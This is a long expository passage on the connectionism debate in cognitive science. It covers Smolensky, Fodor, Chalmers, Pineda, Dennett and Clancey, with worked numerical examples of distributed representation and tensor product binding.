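The circuit network is good evidence that hard rules can describe the behaviour of a system that contains only soft constraints, but weaker evidence that the basic units must be smaller than concepts, because any physics student has the concept of a rising current. The same is true of a network that Smolensky and his colleagues built to represent rooms. It has 40 units for features such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet, and its connections come from people's descriptions of imagined rooms.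 Given a ceiling and an oven, it infers a coffee pot and no fireplace. No unit stands for a bathroom, but a typical bathroom is a state of especially high harmony. The network therefore uses local representations of features to form distributed representations of rooms.

Smolensky's account also differs from Newell's on a point of fact. According to Smolensky, a network takes up to about 100 milliseconds to settle, using all its knowledge at once. Only thinking that lasts several seconds, and so requires many settlings, looks like a sequence of symbolic steps. Newell put access to symbols at about 10 milliseconds, well within the time Smolensky allowed for one settling. Assigning the two accounts to different levels doesn't remove this disagreement.

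Smolensky and Newell are closer at the knowledge level. Smolensky required a cognitive system to keep many goal conditions satisfied in many different environments. A river can maintain only the condition of going downhill, whereas a cockroach keeps itself fed and supplied with oxygen almost anywhere. Newell's agent also qualifies for a knowledge-level description by pursuing goals as circumstances change. One could therefore keep Newell's knowledge level and put a subsymbolic network directly beneath it. The symbol level would then be a useful approximation that the knowledge level did not depend on.

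### When patterns behave like units

In 1986, Smolensky showed that the laws for patterns have the same form as the laws for units in a linear network, the simplest kind, where each unit's new activity is a weighted sum of the current activities. He therefore knew that his later claim, that exact laws hold only among units, is false for such networks.

Two units are enough to demonstrate this. Suppose their activities are u₁ and u₂, and their next activities are

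u₁′ = 0.7u₁ + 0.2u₂
u₂′ = 0.2u₁ + 0.7u₂

In matrix notation, this is u′ = Wu, with W = [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]]. If the network starts in the pattern (1, 1), its next state is (0.9, 0.9), which is the same pattern multiplied by 0.9. If it starts in (1, −1), its next state is (0.5, −0.5), which is that pattern multiplied by 0.5.

Every state of the network is a mixture of these two patterns. The amount of (1, 1) in the mixture is a = (u₁ + u₂)/2, and the amount of (1, −1) is b = (u₁ − u₂)/2. The laws for the patterns are therefore

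a′ = 0.9a
b′ = 0.5b

For example, the state (3, 1) contains 2 of the first pattern and 1 of the second. The pattern laws predict amounts of 1.8 and 0.5, which add up to the state (2.3, 1.3). The unit laws give the same result.

The patterns overlap completely, since each uses both units, but in the new description each behaves like a separate unit connected only to itself. With most other pairs, the two patterns would also be connected to each other, but each pattern's new amount would still be a weighted sum of the old amounts. In general, if the columns of a matrix P are the patterns, the weights between them are P⁻¹WP. This requires as many patterns as units, and no pattern can be a weighted sum of the others.

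In a linear network, then, choosing between a distributed and a local description is like choosing between two sets of axes on a map. We can still tell which description matches the physical parts by damaging a unit. If the first unit fails and stays at 0, the pattern (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), which is half of the first pattern minus half of the second, so a fault in one unit disturbs both patterns.

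However, linear networks can't do much, because a stack of linear layers can only do what a single layer could. Useful networks add a nonlinear step. In many current networks, for instance, a unit's activity is 0 whenever its weighted sum is negative. The table shows what this rule does to the two-unit network when someone sets its starting activities by hand.

| Starting state | Amounts of the two patterns | Weighted sums | Next state | New amounts |
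|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 and 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 and 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (2, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1.4, 0.4 | (1.4, 0.4) | 0.9 and 0.5 |

When the second pattern is present alone, it shrinks to a quarter of its strength and produces some of the first pattern. When the first pattern is also present, the second shrinks by half, as it did in the linear network. No fixed set of weights between the patterns can produce all three rows, even with the same rule about negative sums. The old pattern laws remain exact when neither weighted sum is negative and fail otherwise. Smolensky's comparison with Newton's laws requires a boundary of this kind.

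In the example, the amounts of the two patterns still determine what happens next, because one can convert them into unit activities, apply the rule and convert back. An exact description in terms of patterns therefore exists, but it is more complicated than the one in terms of units. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because Smolensky claimed only that precise descriptions are "generally tractable" at the lower level. A description in terms of concepts is less accurate because people have names for only some of a large network's patterns and leave out the rest.

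Smolensky expected pattern laws to remain fairly accurate in many nonlinear networks, because the units in these networks still begin by calculating a weighted sum and learning usually changes only the weights.

### A code for who loves whom

Approximate laws don't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument, which requires representations with parts. At a debate in 1984, Pylyshyn had suggested finding the parts of a distributed pattern by subtraction. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee would leave a representation of coffee. Smolensky agreed, but said that it would represent coffee as it appears in a cup, with features such as a brown liquid that touches porcelain. Starting from the pattern for a can, a tree or a man with coffee would leave a different pattern. He concluded that a network's representations of a concept are similar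 across contexts but not identical.

Subtraction can't show whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Smolensky (1990) handled this with *tensor product binding*, which represents a structure as a sum of products. Each product combines a *filler*, such as John, with a *role*, such as the lover. The network forms a product by multiplying every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern, which gives a grid of activities.

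Suppose the fillers are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the roles are coming first = (1, 1) and coming second = (1, −1). Each row of a grid corresponds to one number in the filler's pattern, and each column to one number in the role's pattern.

| Structure | First filler × first role | Second filler × second role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | [[1, 1], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [1, −1]] | [[1, 1], [1, −1]] |
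| BA | [[0, 0], [1, 1]] | [[1, −1], [0, 0]] | [[1, −1], [1, 1]] |

The two orders have different codes, although both use the same four units. To find the first item in AB, one multiplies each number in a row by the matching number in the first role, adds the products and divides by 2, which is the sum of the squares of the role's numbers. The top row gives (1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2 = 1, and the bottom row gives (1 × 1 − 1 × 1)/2 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is A. Doing the same with the second role gives (0, 1), which is B.

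Multiplying the two roles number by number and adding the results gives 0, so the roles don't interfere and the method retrieves each filler exactly. If a designer used more roles than the columns could keep apart, the retrieved fillers would contain traces of one another. The codes also grow quickly. With a hundred numbers for each filler and ten for each role, a structure needs a thousand units, and putting one structure inside another multiplies that number again. Géraldine Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky extended the method to structures that contain other structures, as sentences do. The method also gave later researchers a specific kind of code to look for in trained networks, and McCoy and colleagues have since used it to approximate the internal codes of several.

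### Do the parts do anything?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not real parts. When someone writes "John loves Mary" on a Turing machine's tape, the word "John" is physically there, so it can affect what the machine does. In Smolensky's network, only the activities of the units are physically there, and a filler is something a mathematician can calculate from them. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that fillers can't cause anything, so they can't explain why thought respects structure.

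The code for AA shows the force of this objection, unlike the code for AB, where A happens to occupy the top row and B the bottom one. In AA, the first A contributes (1, 1) to the top row and the second contributes (1, −1), so the row becomes (2, 0). Neither contribution is visible in the sum, although the retrieval method still finds A in both positions.

In reply, a connectionist can point to operations that depend on the structure without first retrieving the parts. Suppose a network copies the left column of the grid and reverses the sign of the right column. The code for AB, [[1, 1], [1, −1]], then becomes [[1, −1], [1, 1]], which is the code for BA. This works for any two fillers, because reversing the sign of the second number in each role turns it into the other role. The network applies the same operation in every case, much as the classical rule produces P from any P&Q, but A and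 B never appear separately.

Replacing A with another filler would change the result in a predictable way. The fillers are therefore causes if a cause is anything that changes the outcome when it is changed. If a cause must also have its own physical token, the fillers don't qualify, but Fodor and McLaughlin then need a further argument that only such tokens can explain systematic thought. Their stronger objection is that nothing forces a network to have the right weights, so Smolensky's method shows how a network can be systematic without explaining why every human mind is.

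### Turning active sentences into passive ones

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers tested whether a network could learn to operate directly on distributed codes. He used sentences like "John loves Michael" and their passive forms, like "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words each for the subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

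He first encoded whole sentences using Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory. Each word had a code of 13 numbers. A network received three codes on 39 input units, passed them through 13 middle units and learned to reproduce all three on 39 output units. The activities of the middle units served as a compressed code for the three words. This code also had 13 numbers, so it could take the place of a word in a larger phrase. To encode the passive sentence, the network compressed "is love" and "by John" separately, and then compressed the results together with "Michael". It learned to encode and decode all 250 sentences.

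Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 units in each of its input, middle and output layers, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive form. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. Performance was also perfect from passive to active.

The second network never received the codes for the separate words. Chalmers therefore took the result as a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that sensitivity to structure requires explicit parts. He also argued that the network did not implement a classical algorithm, because a classical algorithm would have to extract the parts first. The experiment rules out a separate decoding stage, but it does not show what the second network's 13 middle units learned to do, and they may have partly separated the words again.

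The test behind the score of 50 out of 50 was also easier than it seems, because the encoder had already learned all 250 sentences and only the transformation had to generalise. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers noted that the encoder generalised poorly when it learned from only a sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this mainly to his choice of word codes and reports perfect generalisation on his original sentences.

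Moreover, with 75 training pairs and five words for each position, each name appeared about 15 times as subject and 15 times as object. The network was tested on new combinations, but probably never on a name in a new position. A speaker who has heard "John" only as a subject can immediately use it as an object, but the experiment did not test this ability. The experiment supports the claim that networks can process structure without unpacking it, which is narrower than the claim that they are as systematic as people.

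Chalmers also objected to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument on purely logical grounds. They had found that networks in which one unit stands for one concept could not represent structure, and they extended this conclusion to distributed networks. He pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to every network, including those that implement a Turing machine. Everyone agrees that a Turing machine can handle structured expressions, so the reasoning must be faulty. This objection works only if their case rests on the one-unit-per-concept examples. In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), Chalmers acknowledged that others read their case as a general argument that structure requires classical parts, which exempts networks that implement symbols. He replied that this version is circular, and his experiment is the better evidence against it.

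### Where the meaning is

If a network can process structure without handling separate symbols, we need a way to tell which systems are symbolic. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991) observed in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* that people usually described symbolic systems as tending to have explicit rules and discrete symbols, and subsymbolic systems as tending to have learned constraints and continuous, distributed codes. In a 1992 essay on Searle's Chinese Room, Chalmers proposed a single criterion. A system is symbolic if the items it computes on are also the items that carry meaning, and subsymbolic if the items it computes on are smaller than those that carry meaning.

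Smolensky had drawn the same contrast in 1987, when he wrote that in his networks "the level of denotation is higher than the level of manipulation". A medical program might contain a rule that if there is fever, infection is a possible cause. The program manipulates the symbol FEVER as a whole, and that symbol also stands for fever. In a distributed network, the equations apply to single units, while a pattern over many units stands for fever. A network with one unit for each concept counts as symbolic under this contrast, even though it computes with numbers and connections.

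This criterion classifies systems by how they work, whether they run on special hardware or on a laptop. But it is clear only once one has decided which items carry meaning. The code in which a duck is 110 is subsymbolic if only whole animals count as meanings, but symbolic if flying and swimming count too. An ordinary computer also stores the word FEVER as a string of bits and computes on the bits, which would seem to make every symbolic program subsymbolic.

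Smolensky's claim about exact laws helps explain why one can ignore the bits in the medical program. The program's rules describe exactly what happens to FEVER as a whole. In a nonlinear network, one generally cannot ignore the units in this way. The linear network is a borderline case because its patterns also obey exact laws, so one can regard either the units or the patterns as the items it computes on. The criterion is most useful where the laws for meaningful patterns are only approximate.

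### Too many kinds of level

By the early 1990s, the debate was framed in terms of levels, but this had not settled it. The psychologist Jay Rueckl took up the problem in *Connectionism and the Notion of Levels* (1991), as did the philosopher William Bechtel in *Levels of Description and Explanation in Cognitive Science* (1994). The debate continued partly because people used "level" for different relations. Broadbent used it to distinguish what a system computes from the machinery that computes it. Fodor and Pylyshyn used it for the relation between a symbolic program and the network that implements it, and Smolensky used it for the relation between an approximate theory and the more exact theory that explains it. Two people could therefore agree that networks are at a lower level than symbols and still disagree about whether networks matter to psychology.

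Bechtel argued that many of these notions were unsuitable for comparing symbolic and connectionist models. He preferred the one biologists use to explain mechanisms, in which the lower level consists of the parts whose organised activity produces what the whole does. A heart pumps blood, for example, because its chambers contract and its valves open in a certain order. On this view, a more detailed description of a system describes a lower level only if it identifies the system's working parts.

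By this standard, Bechtel doubted that either side had found the right level for explaining cognition. The operations in symbolic models are based on things that whole people do, such as writing down sentences and drawing conclusions from them, which is too high a level, while those in connectionist models are based on neurons, which is too low. He concluded that if cognition has its own level between the two, researchers still have to discover how its parts are organised.

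## Is a network simulated on a digital computer really distributed?

Pineda argues that a network on an ordinary computer only simulates distribution. This argument depends on inferring that the representation is local because each number has its own address. A double-exposed digital photograph of two faces suggests why this inference is doubtful. The computer stores the brightness of each pixel at a separate address, but each pixel's brightness combines light from both faces, so erasing a pixel damages both portraits. The representation of each face is therefore distributed across the pixels, even though each pixel is stored locally.

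Pineda's own definition allows for this, because it depends on whether basic concepts share memory. He treats numerals as words that stand for numbers, so a program that keeps −2 at its own address represents the number −2 locally. To find out whether it also represents ducks locally, one has to apply the definition again, with ducks as the concepts.

### Erasing one number

Suppose a memory has to store two associations. The input (1, 1) should give the answer (2, 4), and the input (1, −1) should give (6, 2). A linear network with two inputs and two outputs can store both in four weights:

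W = [[4, −2], [3, 1]]

The top row produces the first number of each output, and the bottom row produces the second. For (1, 1), the network gives (4 − 2, 3 + 1) = (2, 4). For (1, −1), it gives (4 + 2, 3 − 1) = (6, 2). A computer can store the four weights at addresses 20 to 23.

One can build W by making a grid for each association and adding the grids. Each grid contains the product of each number in the answer and each number in the input, divided by 2.

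| Association | Its contribution to the weights |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) gives (2, 4) | [[1, 1], [2, 2]] |
| (1, −1) gives (6, 2) | [[3, −3], [1, −1]] |
| Both | [[4, −2], [3, 1]] |

The −2 at address 21 is the sum of 1 from the first association and −3 from the second. No cell contains the 1 or the −3 separately. If a fault sets the −2 to 0, the answers become (4, 4) and (4, 2), and the first number in each is wrong.

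A lookup table could store the same associations by listing the answers. It would also need four cells, to hold 2, 4, 6 and 2. If a fault sets the 6 to 0, the answer to (1, −1) changes from (6, 2) to (0, 2), but the answer to (1, 1) stays correct.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the lookup table has no answer for any other input. The network answers (1, 0) with (4, 3), which is halfway between its two stored answers. A third program removes this difference. It stores the same four numbers as the lookup table, but first calculates half the sum and half the difference of the inputs:

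s = (x₁ + x₂)/2
d = (x₁ − x₂)/2

It then multiplies (2, 4) by s and (6, 2) by d, and adds the results. This gives the same answer as W for every input. The table shows what happens when one stored number in each program becomes 0.

| Program | Stored numbers | Number lost | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4, −2, 3, 1 | −2 | (4, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Lookup table | 2, 4, 6, 2 | 6 | (2, 4) | (0, 2) |
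| Sum and difference | 2, 4, 6, 2 | 6 | (2, 4) | (0, 2) |

The network and the sum-and-difference program compute the same function, can run on the same computer, and store each number at its own address. But losing one number damages both associations in the network and only one in the other program. The wrong answers appear in the computer's memory whether or not anyone interprets them. The sharing of numbers between associations is therefore a property of the program, and Pineda is wrong to say it exists only in people's descriptions.

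He is right that the cells alone don't determine whether the storage is distributed, because someone has to specify which items the memory stores. Storing (4, 3) as the answer to (1, 0) and (−2, 1) as the answer to (0, 1) would produce the same weights. For those two associations the network is local, since each column of W holds one answer, and losing the −2 would damage only the second answer. But once the items are specified, the program determines whether they share cells.

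The erasure test can show that several items depend on one cell, but telling a rule from a superposition also requires examining what the cell contributes. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Setting the 32 to 0 makes every answer wrong, but nobody would call the program a distributed memory of temperatures. The 32 stands for one thing, the melting point of ice in Fahrenheit, and belongs to a general rule, while the −2 in W is only a mixture of two unrelated answers. In a trained network, the same weight may be part of both a rule and a superposition. Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of connection strengths as a very large set of small, plausible inferences between features, which together also store particular items.

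### Copying, order and format

Pineda could reply that an ordinary program still treats its weights differently from how a truly distributed system would. He holds that a Turing machine conserves information, since reading a cell always returns exactly what the machine last wrote there. A programmer can copy the −2 to address 24, wait for the fault and copy it back, which restores both associations. The processor also handles the weights one at a time instead of all at once. And the sum-and-difference program shows that a computer could hold the same function in a local format.

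Copying the cell back restores both associations, as one would expect if they share it. Removing just one association is harder. Subtracting [[3, −3], [1, −1]] from W leaves [[1, 1], [2, 2]], which still gives the correct output for (1, 1) but now gives (0, 0) for (1, −1). The subtraction changes all four cells and requires a separate record of the association, because one can't tell from the weights which pairs someone stored.

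This matters for Pineda's argument because he distinguishes conserving symbols from taking a compound apart without losing information. He says a Turing machine can do both, but distributed representations have only a limited ability to do the second. The program that simulates the network conserves its numerals perfectly but can't recover the stored associations from them. By Pineda's standard, then, it behaves like a local memory for numbers and a distributed one for associations.

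Even the clean subtraction depends on choosing orthogonal inputs. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't interfere with each other, like the two roles in Smolensky's code. Hinton and colleagues note that orthogonal patterns also prevent automatic generalisation. With overlapping inputs, adding the grids in this way would produce errors before any cell failed.

Parallel operation and shared storage can occur separately. In *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, Pineda attributes the power of distributed representation to "coordinated simultaneous computing" at all the cells, and he regards this parallelism as more than a detail of implementation. But W gives the same answers whether a processor multiplies the weights one at a time or all together. Conversely, a chip could compare an input with every entry in a lookup table at once, even though each entry has its own cells. Serial operation does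 undermine claims about speed, such as the claim that a network finds a memory in a few steps, because a laptop may need millions of steps to simulate those few.

The availability of a local format proves even less, since it shows only that someone could write another program, not how the present one stores its associations. For large networks, that other program may also be impossible to build. The digit images in Pineda's experiments have 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so a lookup table covering every possible image would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries. The sum-and-difference method doesn't help either, because it requires a linear network.

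### The table memory on the same computer

Pineda says distribution is only simulated in neural networks but actual in his table memory. This distinction is hard to maintain on an ordinary computer because, with current technology, the table also runs as a simulation on Turing machines, as Pineda acknowledges in *The Mode of Computing*.

The erasure test gives a mixed result for the table that holds functions 1247 and 2645. Erasing the mark for value 4 in the third column makes the memory reject both functions, because both use that cell. Erasing the mark for value 1 in the first column makes it reject only 1247. In the network, however, all four weights contribute to both associations. The network is therefore at least as distributed as the table if sharing cells is the criterion, but both are local if separate addresses are enough to make a program local.

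Pineda might reply that overlap is part of the table's format, whereas a network's program contains only arithmetic. But the table's program contains only logical operations on single cells. None of its instructions refers to function 1247 as a whole, just as none of the network's instructions refers to an association.

The table does differ in using what Morales and colleagues describe as a more transparent notion of distributed representation. That is a good reason to prefer it for some purposes, but it doesn't make the table more truly distributed when it runs on a laptop. Pineda could consistently hold that neither system is truly distributed until it runs on parallel hardware, but he would then have to give up the contrast between them.

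### When a simulation is the real thing

Chalmers (2012) argued in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that a simulation lacks some properties of its original but really has others. He was replying to the objection, made by Searle and others, that a computer model of a mind is no more a mind than a model of a hurricane is a hurricane.

His account starts with what it means for a physical system to implement a computation. The system's states must map onto the computation's states in such a way that, whenever the computation would move from one state to another, the system's physical state reliably causes the corresponding change. If the computation's state has several parts, such as the squares of a tape or the units of a network, each part must correspond to a separate part of the system.

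This requirement is strict enough to answer another of Searle's objections, that even his wall implements the word processor WordStar under a suitable interpretation. Chalmers considers a computation with 1,000 parts, each of which can take 10 values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a system that implements it must respond correctly in all of them, including those that never occur. A wall would almost certainly fail, and so would a printed record of one run of the network, because changing the −2 on the paper would not change the answers printed below it. The erasure test examines the same kind of dependence, since it concerns what the program would do if one of its numbers were different.

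Chalmers calls a property an *organisational invariant* if it depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another. Flying is not an organisational invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground could keep the same internal organisation. Being a hurricane is not one either, because it requires wind. Chalmers argues that most mental properties are organisational invariants. This claim remains controversial, especially for consciousness. It is much easier to argue that distribution is an organisational invariant, because whether two associations share a weight depends on which parts affect which answers, and a simulation that keeps those dependencies also keeps the sharing.

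Chalmers's argument implies that a network simulated on a laptop keeps the causal relations between its units, even though the units never act on one another directly and a single processor reads each number and writes the next. He discusses an extreme version of this arrangement, in which small demons replace the neurons in a brain and do the same work. Neighbouring demons then merge until only one remains, which keeps track of everything with marks on paper. He argues that the marks still affect one another in the pattern of the original neurons, through the demon. A laptop's processor plays the same role as the demon. A whole round of its operations has to count as a single step of the network, but Chalmers allows some freedom of this kind for every type of machine.

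Some philosophers don't accept that such a mapping is enough. Miłkowski objects in *Beyond Formal Structure* that the abstract models of computability theory, including the one Chalmers prefers, leave out the causal structure of physical computers. The *Review of Physical Computation* recounts that Gualtiero Piccinini had proposed in his 2003 dissertation to treat physical computation as a kind of mechanism. On a mechanistic view, one would ask which parts of the laptop carry out the computation. Its memory cells and arithmetic circuits do, but no wire in it connects one unit of the network to another. This supports Pineda's description of the network as a virtual machine, but not his conclusion about distribution, because the cells at addresses 20 to 23 are among the parts that carry out the computation, and each contributes to both associations.

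Newell's theory also gives little reason to regard a virtual machine as unreal. Newell remarked that at the program level one can construct any system within any other, apart from some rigidity in how the data is encoded. People do this whenever they create a programming language. Pineda mentions Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, whose interpreter programmers can write in another language, C. Nobody concludes that a Prolog program only simulates Prolog. Similarly, the program that runs a network can store numbers locally while the network itself stores associations in shared weights. Chalmers points out that a machine can implement several computations at once, as his own desktop computer did when it ran a text editor and a clock.

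Newell's remark is less helpful to connectionists who want networks to count as a separate level. He added that systems built within a level normally contribute nothing special to the hierarchy of levels. A network simulated on a laptop would then be one more system at the program level, even though it is distributed.

A network simulated on a laptop lacks some of the fault tolerance that people associate with distribution. A network of separate physical units may keep working when any one of them fails. In a simulation of a large network, a fault in one weight may also do little harm, but a fault in the processor can stop every unit because they all depend on it.

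### Weights that do the arithmetic

Engineers can also build networks whose weights are physical devices. Some use memristors, electrical components that hold the resistance they were last set to, even without power. A memristor stores a weight as its conductance, or how easily current passes through it, and the same device multiplies the input by that weight.

In the usual arrangement, input wires cross output wires, with a memristor at each crossing. Each input is a voltage, and the current through each memristor equals the voltage times the memristor's conductance. The currents that reach the same output wire add up, which gives the weighted sum that a laptop would calculate step by step.

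A chip would need devices with conductances of 4 and 2 to produce the top row of W. Since a conductance can't be negative, the second device sends its current to a separate wire, and the circuit subtracts that wire's total from the first wire's total. With input voltages of 1 and 1, the result is 4 − 2 = 2. With 1 and −1, it is 4 − (−2) = 6.

*Hardware-Adaptive and Superlinear-Capacity Memristor-based Associative Memory* (2025) applies this technology to a Hopfield network, which retrieves a whole pattern from an incomplete or distorted one. It lists high speed and low energy use among the benefits of storing and computing in the same place. It says such memories have been hard to use in practice because engineers usually calculate the weights in advance, without accounting for the non-ideal behavior of real devices. The paper's method adapts to the devices, and the number of patterns it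 can store grows more than proportionally with the network's size.

In the two-association memory, a small error in one device affects both associations because they share the same storage. If the conductance of 2 drifts to 1.9, the answers become (2.1, 4) and (5.9, 2). The next table compares this chip with the laptop.

| | Laptop | Memristor chip |
|---|---|---|
| What stores the −2 | A numeral in a memory cell | A conductance of 2 on a subtracting wire |
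| What multiplies it by the input | The processor, after fetching it | The device itself |
| When the multiplications happen | One or several at a time | All at once |
| Copying the weight | Exact | Approximate |
| Effect of losing it | Both associations change | Both associations change |

Moving the network to the chip would undermine several of Pineda's premises. The weights would no longer be symbols, no program would fetch them during the calculation, and nobody could copy them perfectly. A practical chip may still need digital circuits to set the weights and convert the signals, but the network's main operation would be physical. The network would also be much harder to describe as a virtual machine on a Turing machine. In 2024, Pineda accepted that special hardware could run networks without manipulating symbols.

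The sharing, however, would be the same. Losing the device would produce the same two wrong answers as losing the number at address 21. The chip also keeps each weight in its own place, and each connection between neurons in the brain has a physical location too. If a separate place for every weight were enough to make a network local, the chip and the brain would both be local, and connectionists would have no example of a distributed system. Pineda's argument is therefore more convincing about what kind of machine runs a network than about how the network stores what it has learned.

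### What equivalence leaves open

Pineda cites proofs that networks and Turing machines can compute the same functions, but these proofs concern idealised machines. The four-weight memory, whether on a laptop or a chip, can't do everything a Turing machine can. The equivalence does imply that no one should expect the networks covered by the proofs to solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve, such as determining for any program and input whether the program will ever stop.

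Analogue hardware probably doesn't change this. Although its quantities vary continuously, Chalmers argues that a digital simulation can approximate them as closely as anyone likes, and that noise in physical systems makes any remaining difference irrelevant. A laptop could therefore reproduce the chip's useful behaviour, though perhaps much more slowly and using more energy.

None of this determines how a machine represents anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the mathematical theory of computation deals with abstract objects and largely ignores their physical implementation. Chalmers also notes that some Turing machines, like distributed networks, compute on items smaller than those that carry meaning, so equivalence with a Turing machine doesn't show that a network is symbolic in the sense of computing on the items that carry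 meaning.

Pineda lists three idealisations in Turing's model: memory is unlimited, computation takes no time and the machine never malfunctions. The third makes the model unsuitable for deciding whether storage is shared. The network and the sum-and-difference program are equivalent as long as nothing goes wrong, so the difference in how they store their associations appears only when a cell fails or someone changes it.

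## Does knowledge belong to the network or to its interpreter?

Whether two associations share a weight is a fact about a program, but it does not show that the program knows either association. The weights might be like the ink in a book, which conveys knowledge only to readers. Newell, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the computer scientist William Clancey and Pineda all accept that observers describe a system as knowing things, but they disagree about what makes such a description true. For Newell, it is true if the system's behaviour follows, by the principle of rationality, from the knowledge they attribute to it, and whether it does is a fact about the system.

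### Beliefs as patterns

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compared three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, so one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

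This is very close to Newell's method, but Dennett drew a different conclusion. He held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs. Newell had read Dennett's earlier essays as making the levels depend on the observer. But in 1981 Dennett called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, though people can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance. Young and West find his position confusing for this reason.

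A later paper is clearer. In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), he printed six versions of a picture made of 900 dots, in which five black bars stand on a white background. Random errors spoiled some versions much more than others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can also send a short description of the bars and a list of the wrong dots. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of it. With an efficient code, the list of errors has roughly these lengths:

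| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 25%, describing the bars still saves some bits, so the pattern is real although it fits poorly. At 50%, the pattern is gone. Beliefs can be real in the same way. If Ana travels to the station a hundred times, "she takes the cheapest dry way she knows of, except on these four days" is much shorter than a list of her movements, and it also lets us predict her next trip.

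In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human movements by physics alone. An Earthling predicts that someone who stops at a shop for a bottle will get back into the car and drive on. The Martian may calculate every turn correctly, but the Earthling's success will look like magic to the Martian, who has missed a pattern that holds across many possible routes.

Dennett applies the intentional stance generously, to thermostats, clams and even lightning, which an electrician told him always "wants" to find the best way to the ground. For a thermostat, the design stance gives an equally short description, so talk of belief adds almost nothing. But for a large neural network, the alternative to saying that it knows the capital of France may be a calculation with billions of weights, which few people could use to make a prediction.

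The two views also differ in what they require inside the system. Newell put a symbol level directly beneath the knowledge level, while Dennett's patterns can exist in behaviour regardless of what produces it. Basden observes that neural networks seem to lack a symbol level but still give results that are meaningful at the knowledge level. If that is right, it is a problem for Newell's hierarchy but not for Dennett's view.

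### Clancey and Pineda

Clancey worked on expert systems, programs that contain rules collected from human specialists. Their builders spoke of extracting knowledge from an expert's head. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, Clancey (1989) objected that knowledge "is not a substance that can be stored". In his view, an observer ascribes knowledge to an agent to explain how it repeatedly interacts with its surroundings, so the description covers both the agent and its environment.

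Clancey compares knowledge to tennis elbow, which results from a long history of playing. No process inside the arm alone explains the condition, and neither does anything about tennis courts. He considers it a category mistake to look for knowledge inside the agent, like looking for a university among the members of its colleges.

The comparison supports only part of his claim. A history of playing explains how the elbow became sore, but the soreness now depends on damaged tissue, which the player still has after leaving the court. Similarly, we need to mention the training data to explain why a network has its weights, but a copy of those weights will give the same answers on another computer. The environment helps determine what the network's states are about, but the states themselves produce its answers.

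Clancey quoted Newell's remark that no physical structure in the agent is the knowledge, and took it to mean that hidden representations do not produce intelligent behaviour. Newell's claim was weaker, since he still thought a symbol system inside the agent produces the behaviour.

Like Clancey, Pineda holds that knowledge-level descriptions belong to people, but the two disagree on most of what follows. Pineda says the knowledge is the interpreters' own understanding of what a machine's symbols mean, whereas Clancey's observer describes another agent's behaviour and can get it wrong.

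| | Clancey | Pineda |
|---|---|---|
| What the description is about | An agent interacting with its environment | The meaning of a machine's symbols |
| What would change it | A different environment or history | A different interpretation |
| Human knowledge | Also something an observer ascribes | The source of all interpretation |
| Stored symbols | People have none hidden in their heads | Digital computers have them |

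The third row matters most for neural networks. Clancey treats people and machines alike, since he regards a human expert's knowledge, like a program's, as an observer's description. If networks lack knowledge on his view because nothing inside them is the knowledge, then people lack it too. Pineda does distinguish people from machines, and has to defend the distinction with his claims about understanding and consciousness.

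### Whose categories are they?

A more specific complaint is that people put the knowledge into a network when they choose how to code its inputs and outputs. Verschure's *Connectionist explanation* makes this complaint about NETtalk, a network from 1986 that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk received seven characters at a time, with one input unit for each possible character in each position. Its output units stood for features of speech, such as whether a sound is nasal or voiced. After training, it correctly pronounced 95% of the words it had practised and 78% of new ones.

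The network's designers found that the patterns in its middle units fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. Nobody had programmed this division, and admirers wrote that the network had found it itself. But the division was already in the answers that the network had to learn. When Verschure sorted the designers' list of 51 speech sounds into vowels and consonants, the output features that coded about 95% of the vowels coded only about 5% of the consonants, and vice versa.

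Verschure contrasted this with a network that learned to tell the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. Its inputs were measurements of the sound's spectrum, which nobody had sorted into categories. With 24 middle units it was 99.8% accurate, but its designers could not say what feature each unit stood for. He concluded that recognisable symbols emerge in a network only if the designer has put them in.

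This is a convincing explanation of the vowels and consonants, but a much less convincing account of everything NETtalk had learned. The output code distinguishes vowels from consonants, but it doesn't specify how to pronounce the "c" in a new word. The network learned this from examples, and it usually generalised correctly.

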